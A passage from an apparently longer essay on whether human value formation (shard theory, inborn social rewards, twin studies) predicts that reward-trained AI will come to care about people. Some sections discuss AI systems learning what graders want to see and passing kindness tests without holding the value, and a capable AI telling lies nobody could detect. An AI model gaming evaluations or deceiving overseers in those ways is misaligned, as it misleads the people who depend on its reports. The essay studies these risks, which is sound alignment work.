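Someone who stops believing in God after years of trying to serve him has lost the object of a central value. In *Religious Residue* (2021), Daryl Van Tongeren and colleagues compared people who were currently, formerly and never religious. In a study of 3,071 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Hong Kong, the formerly religious differed from both other groups and tended to fall between them. In another study of 31,604 people, those who had left a religion were still relatively likely to volunteer.

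This suggests that a value can outlast the belief that first supported it. It doesn't show that the value of serving God moved to a successor concept. A person who volunteered at a church kitchen was probably also rewarded by the company and by the thanks of the people who ate there. Several values may therefore have supported the same habit, and only the value of serving God lost its object. As Wei Dai noted, she also kept her ordinary categories for people.

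Changes in whom people care about morally show more directly that care follows when people's model of the world improves. Until the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborns with little or no anaesthetic, partly because many doctors believed that newborns hardly felt pain. Surgeons changed their practice as evidence against this belief grew. In 2021, Jonathan Birch and colleagues reviewed more than 300 studies for the British government and concluded that octopuses and crabs are sentient, meaning they can have feelings such as pain. Parliament included these animals in a new animal welfare law the following year.

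In both cases, people already wanted to spare creatures that could suffer, and they learned that the category was larger than they had thought. This is like Ruth's AI discovering that she wants a kayak. The splitting of "want" is more like what happened to "alive". For most of history, a person's heartbeat and brain function ended within minutes of each other. Mechanical ventilators then made it possible for the heart to keep beating after brain function had ended, and in 1968 a committee at Harvard proposed that doctors treat the permanent loss of brain function as death. Many countries accepted this, but Japan didn't allow surgeons to take organs from brain-dead donors until 1997, and some families still regard a relative with a beating heart as living. People who shared a value and agreed on the medical facts came to attach that value to different things, some to brain function and others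 to a heartbeat.

People's values can also distort their model of other minds, which is supposed to guide those values. In *Don't Mind Meat?* (2012), Brock Bastian and colleagues found that people attributed less of a mind to the animals they ate, especially when they expected to eat meat soon afterwards. Byrnes thinks we constantly decide, without noticing, whether to empathise with someone or shut them out, based partly on which feels better. Some people regard bees as little machines until their friends start to care about bees, and the change can also go the other way. An AI that learned compassion from human examples could learn this habit too.

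### What a genome can point to

Turner and Pope's second premise is that the genome can't refer to learned concepts. Turner defends it in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) by imagining an engineer who wants an AI to value trees. The trained network will probably have a concept of a tree. But before training, nobody knows which pattern of internal activity will represent it, so the engineer can't write a reward function that detects that pattern.

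The same difficulty arises for the genome with death, family or cheating on a partner. The genome can connect a circuit to the cells at the back of the eye, because those cells always grow in the same place, so an inborn detector of cute faces is possible. Turner thinks an inborn detector of *thoughts* about one's family is not possible, because each brain stores its concept of family differently. This makes it very hard to explain why people care about one another.

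Turner sees three ways out:

- The genome overcame the difficulty by a method that AI designers could also use.
- It overcame the difficulty by a method they can't copy.
- It never overcame the difficulty, and most human values grow out of simpler machinery.

Turner favours the third explanation. One possible objection is that the genome could tell a circuit where to look for the concept of a person, if everyone's brain develops so regularly that the concept always forms in the same position relative to the areas for edges and shapes. But the brains of people who are blind from birth develop a very different layout, and these people care about others too. In July 2022, Turner put the chance that the genome has some other way to detect thoughts about people below 4%. After a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Turner raised the estimate to about 8% for several interesting kinds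 of thought. In August, Turner lowered it to 3%, partly because of old research on newly hatched chicks. Their pecking seems to develop from movements they make inside the egg, although biologists had assumed it was an instinct.

These estimates seem too confident, because a circuit can become connected to a concept even if the concept's location isn't specified in advance. One commenter imagined a genome that stored a few crude pictures of trees and, once the brain had matured, connected a reward to whichever cell responded most strongly to them. This is much the same as Byrnes's plan to use labelled videos to find an AI's concept of flourishing.

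Another commenter pointed to imprinting, in which a newly hatched gosling follows the first large moving thing it sees. This inborn rule is crude, but that thing is nearly always the mother, so the gosling learns a concept of its mother, which then guides it in place of the rule. If the gosling sees a human first, it follows the human instead.

### From faces to strangers

A small calculation shows how an inborn cue could lead to concern for people one has never seen. Suppose a child's brain has an inborn detector that gives a signal of 1 when it picks up a face or a voice and 0 otherwise. Another part of the brain learns to predict this signal from whatever features are active in her world model:

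**change in weight = learning rate × (signal − prediction) × *x***

Suppose the inborn detector responds in 80% of the moments when somebody is there and, because of dolls and radios, in 2% of the moments when nobody is. The prediction then settles at 0.02 when the feature "person" is inactive and 0.80 when it is fully active. Years later, she reads about a refugee. She sees no face and hears no voice, so the detector stays at zero. But if the story activates "person" at 0.5, the prediction is 0.02 + 0.78 × 0.5, or 0.41. If her social rewards depend on the prediction, she can feel something for the refugee.

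A table of statistics might activate "person" at only 0.1, which gives a prediction of about 0.10. This could be why Rokia's story raised more money than the figures did. The prediction in this example is also unstable, a problem that resembles Byrnes's dilemma about whether to keep updating an AI's reactions. Each time the reader in the example reads about a refugee and no face appears, the rule lowers the prediction a little. If nothing limits this learning, her brain will eventually learn that people in newspapers never produce faces, and her sympathy for them will fade.

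Byrnes believes that inborn social rewards of this kind explain much of human kindness. He thinks the brain starts with rough detectors for other people, based on faces, gait, the sound of speech and soft touch. These reliably lead us to treat family members as people and bacteria as things, with many disputed cases in between, such as flies. Once the brain classifies something as a person and a friend, two rewards apply. *Sympathy reward* makes it pleasant to think that the friend is happy and unpleasant to think that she is suffering. *Approval reward* makes it pleasant to think that she admires us.

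This account covers some of the abstract cases that impressed Turner and Pope. Byrnes notes that people care how they would appear to Jesus, or even to a cartoon character. A woman who keeps a promise to her dead father may be moved by the thought of his approval, but she might also value his wishes for their own sake. Most people in her position would probably refuse a drug that made them falsely believe they had kept the promise. This suggests that they want more than approval, although approval may be how the value began.

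Byrnes and the founders of shard theory agree that people learn most of what they value, but disagree about what the human reward system responds to. If Byrnes is right, it responds to beliefs about other people's feelings, using detectors it has trained on crude cues. Human kindness would then show how a learner turns out when it is rewarded for other people's happiness, and would be much weaker evidence about a learner rewarded for passing tests.

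Psychopathy gives some support to this reading. People with strongly psychopathic traits grow up in ordinary families and can be very good at working out what others want, but they feel little concern for them. They seem to have the concept of what others want and much of the usual experience, but appear to lack the normal emotional response to another person's distress.

### Values that run in families

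The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller thinks that shard theory leaves too little to the genes. In *The heritability of human values* (2022), he calls it a relatively "Blank Slate" theory and sets it against a large body of research on twins. Heritability is the share of the differences between people in some population that comes from differences in their genes. The simplest estimate compares identical twins, who have the same genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary:

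**heritability = 2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between fraternal twins)**

Miller puts the heritability of political values at 40%. That is the result if identical twins' political views correlate at 0.5 and fraternal twins' at 0.3, because heritability is twice the difference between the two correlations. He cites an analysis of 17,804 traits in more than 14 million pairs of twins, in which heritability averaged 49% and growing up in the same home usually made very little difference. Religious belief, moral intuitions and concern for others are also heritable to some degree.

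Political and religious values can be heritable without a gene that refers to politics or God. Suppose two children learn by the same rule, but their genes make a friend's smile more rewarding for one child (a reward of 1) than for the other (0.6). If both start with a 50% chance of approaching the friend and a learning rate of 0.1, the first smile adds 0.05 to the first child's weight on "friend" and 0.03 to the second's. A twin study would find that valuing friendship is heritable, although the genes affected only the response to smiles.

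Pope replied that he would have guessed that genes explain about half of the variation in a typical trait, including values. He said that shard theory limits how genes can influence values but makes no strong prediction about how much they do, except that it rules out extreme genetic determinism. Turner added that mathematical ability also seems to be heritable, though our ancestors faced little evolutionary pressure to do algebra.

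Miller had also objected that genes build hearts without scanning a finished heart, so they should be able to build values the same way. But a heart grows in the same place and does the same job in everyone. Turner and Pope are concerned with how an inborn circuit could find something that each brain builds differently. Pope compared this difficulty to the limits chemistry places on a cell. Cells work within those limits, and knowing the limits helps biologists find out how.

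They also disagreed about what changes in heritability with age show. Miller argued that if genes only set up some early rewards, their influence should shrink as experience accumulates. Instead, the heritability of intelligence rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood, and concern for others becomes more heritable between the ages of two and seven. Byrnes replied that he would expect this if people differ in their inborn rewards, because they take years to find the ways of living that suit those rewards. For example, Alice's rewards might make authoritarian ideas attractive to her, but if nobody mentions such ideas during her sheltered childhood, she can adopt them only after she leaves home and encounters them.

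Miller welcomed these replies but thought they missed part of his criticism. Biologists who study animals begin by asking what problem a behaviour solved for the animal's ancestors, but shard theorists rarely ask this about people. He thinks calling jealousy "learned", for example, kept psychologists from noticing that it has specific functions. A trait may also depend on experience and still be an adaptation, because its development can rely on stable features of the world, such as gravity or the presence of a mother, as well as on genes.

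The twin studies don't refute shard theory, but Miller's point about function weakens the argument from people to machines. Byrnes estimates that it would take thousands of lines of code to describe our inborn rewards and millions or billions to describe everything an adult wants. The rewards are therefore simple compared with the values that grow out of them, as Turner and Pope's argument requires. But evolution selected those thousands of lines over hundreds of millions of years, keeping the rewards of those who looked after their children and got on with their neighbours. An arbitrary set of equally simple rewards might produce nothing like human care.

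### Rewards without hunger or faces

A language model's training differs from a childhood in ways that could help or hurt. The model doesn't need food or company. It also has the concept of wanting before its first reward, whereas a baby receives comfort from her mother long before she understands that her mother has wants. The model might therefore skip the childish stage of valuing smiles.

But by then the AI also has a concept of what the grader will believe. A toddler can't work out how her parents decide when to praise her and adjust her kindness to fit. By the time she can, she has been kind for other reasons for years, and some of those habits may last.

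### Kindness between unequals

People usually live among others of about equal power who can punish them for being cruel. One critic of Turner and Pope doubted that human kindness would survive without this balance of power. We treat animals much worse than we treat one another, and the critic wouldn't expect someone who had held all the power in the world since birth to care much about anybody else.

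Others pointed to exceptions. Parents have enormous power over small children, and most of them use it kindly. Some people love their pets or give up meat for the sake of animals that could never repay them. These cases show that a mind can value something much weaker than itself. They don't fully remove the worry, because parents are also restrained by neighbours, relatives and courts, and have strong inborn feelings for their own children.

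Byrnes was undecided on this and wrote the argument as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist observes that when Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. This deters him only because getting caught seems at least slightly possible. A very capable AI could find lies that nobody could detect, so imagining getting caught would not deter it. The optimist replies that people also take pride in being honest, and that this pride doesn't depend on an audience. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power in Singapore for thirty years and, in the optimist's opinion, stayed fairly sane and humble. The pessimist suspects that pride needs occasional real approval and real shame to last.

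The evidence from people can't settle this, because even dictators are restrained by their dependence on generals and bodyguards. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, written at Britain's AI Security Institute, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out that today's AI systems are already not constrained by social norms and institutions as people are.

### How much people vary

People vary widely in kindness. Some give a kidney to a stranger, and others torture for pleasure. Critics take this variation as a sign that human learning produces care unreliably, while Pope takes it as grounds for optimism. He argues that if the process behind human kindness were already at its limit, people would differ very little in how kind they are. Choosing the kindest person out of a thousand requires only about 10 bits of selection, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and that person may be far kinder than average.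 He compares this to flight, where no bird can lift a ton, but engineers used the aerodynamics of wings to build aircraft that can.

His conclusion depends on being able to tell which person, or which AI, is the kindest. Suppose designers train 1,000 AIs with slightly different rewards, and 100 of them really value what people want. All 100 pass a test of kindness. If 30% of the other 900 also pass because they have learned what graders like to see, then 370 pass, and only 27% of these have the intended value. A harder test raises that percentage only if it screens out a larger share of the 270 that lack the value than of the 100 that have it.

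Variation also protects human societies, because a cruel person usually has kinder neighbours who can restrain him. The users of one AI wouldn't have this protection, because if a company runs millions of copies of one model, every copy has the same values, and an unlucky result in training affects all of its users.

### What happened to raising children

Carl Shulman, who researches the long-term effects of AI, raised a different doubt in a discussion of Soares's reply to the diamond story. Another participant had asked whether people would stop having children as they became more intelligent and powerful, and expected the answer to be no. Shulman thought there was a substantial chance that they eventually would. People with more education and income tend to have fewer children. They spend the money on other things, have sex with contraception and keep pets. New technology lets people enjoy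 pleasures that used to come with parenthood without having children, and the religions that encouraged large families have lost much of their influence.

Fertility figures support part of this. The economist David Weil (2025) says that fertility in almost all developed countries is well below the level needed to replace the population and will probably stay there, and that the United States stopped being an exception after 2008. Replacement requires 2.1 children per woman. At 1.6, each generation is about 76% as large as the one before, and after ten generations, a generation would be 7% of the original size. He adds that no economic force in rich countries holds fertility near replacement.

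But people can have fewer children without caring less about them. IZA World of Labor's *The quantity–quality fertility–education trade-off* reports that from 1970 to 2019, countries with lower fertility had higher incomes and spent more on education, though it doesn't establish which caused which. Some parents may have fewer children so that they can do more for each one. They would still care about their children as much, but that care would now lower the birth rate.

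The other participant replied that most people in rich countries still have children, and that some want a great many. This could greatly affect the population. Suppose 90% of people average 1.4 children, 10% average 3.4, and children always copy their parents' family size. The overall average is 1.6, as before. But in a population that starts with 100 people, after five generations the first group would shrink from 90 to about 12 and the second would grow from 10 to about 111, making large families normal again. In reality, many children of large families choose small ones, so the recovery would be slower or might not happen.

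A lineage can recover in this way because people who keep the value leave more descendants. But if an invention separates what Ruth wants from the things that used to accompany it, and her AI values the things, nothing automatically replaces it with an AI that values what she wants. Parenthood and its pleasures went together throughout human history until contraception separated them, a period far longer than any training run.

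### Nobody chose the target

One critic thought the argument from people was empty, because we infer human values from how people behave and then find that people mostly behave in accordance with those values. The critic compared this to a magician who looks at the card someone has picked and announces that it was the one he had in mind. A society wouldn't last if common behaviour were terrible for it, so we should expect to observe mostly tolerable behaviour whatever the learning process is like. The critic thought a better test would be to see what people do when their actions can't have consequences for them, and didn't expect people to reliably behave well in that case.

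Another participant answered that brain research provides evidence about the rewards without relying on how people behave. It does, but evidence that the brain rewards company and sweetness doesn't show that anything was aiming at care for future generations.

The objection is right that reinforcement can't be relied on to produce care for abstract things, but it goes too far in implying that reinforcement can't produce it at all. AIXI, as defined, could never care about a dog except as a source of observations that bring reward. People, however, care about dogs, strangers and the dead, and many would refuse to be deceived about them. So a learning system can come to value things it knows only through its own concepts, without anyone having to define those things or find them in its brain.

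To estimate how often a chosen value takes hold, we need cases where somebody picked the value beforehand, as parents do when they bring up a child in their religion. They begin early, praise the right behaviour for years, and usually have help from relatives and a congregation. In a survey of nearly 37,000 American adults in 2023 and 2024, the Pew Research Center found that 35% no longer had the religious identity they grew up with. This suggests that a religious upbringing often fails to attach a person to one particular abstract thing, although many of these adults may have kept much of what their parents cared about, and a child can have good reasons to change her mind.

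Parents are at a disadvantage, as Byrnes noted in his reply to Miller, because they have no direct access to a child's reward system and can't read her thoughts to find out what they are reinforcing. AI designers control every reward and can read some of a network's concepts, so they may succeed more often than parents do. No family has ever had those tools, so designers can't use evidence from humans to predict how much the tools will help.
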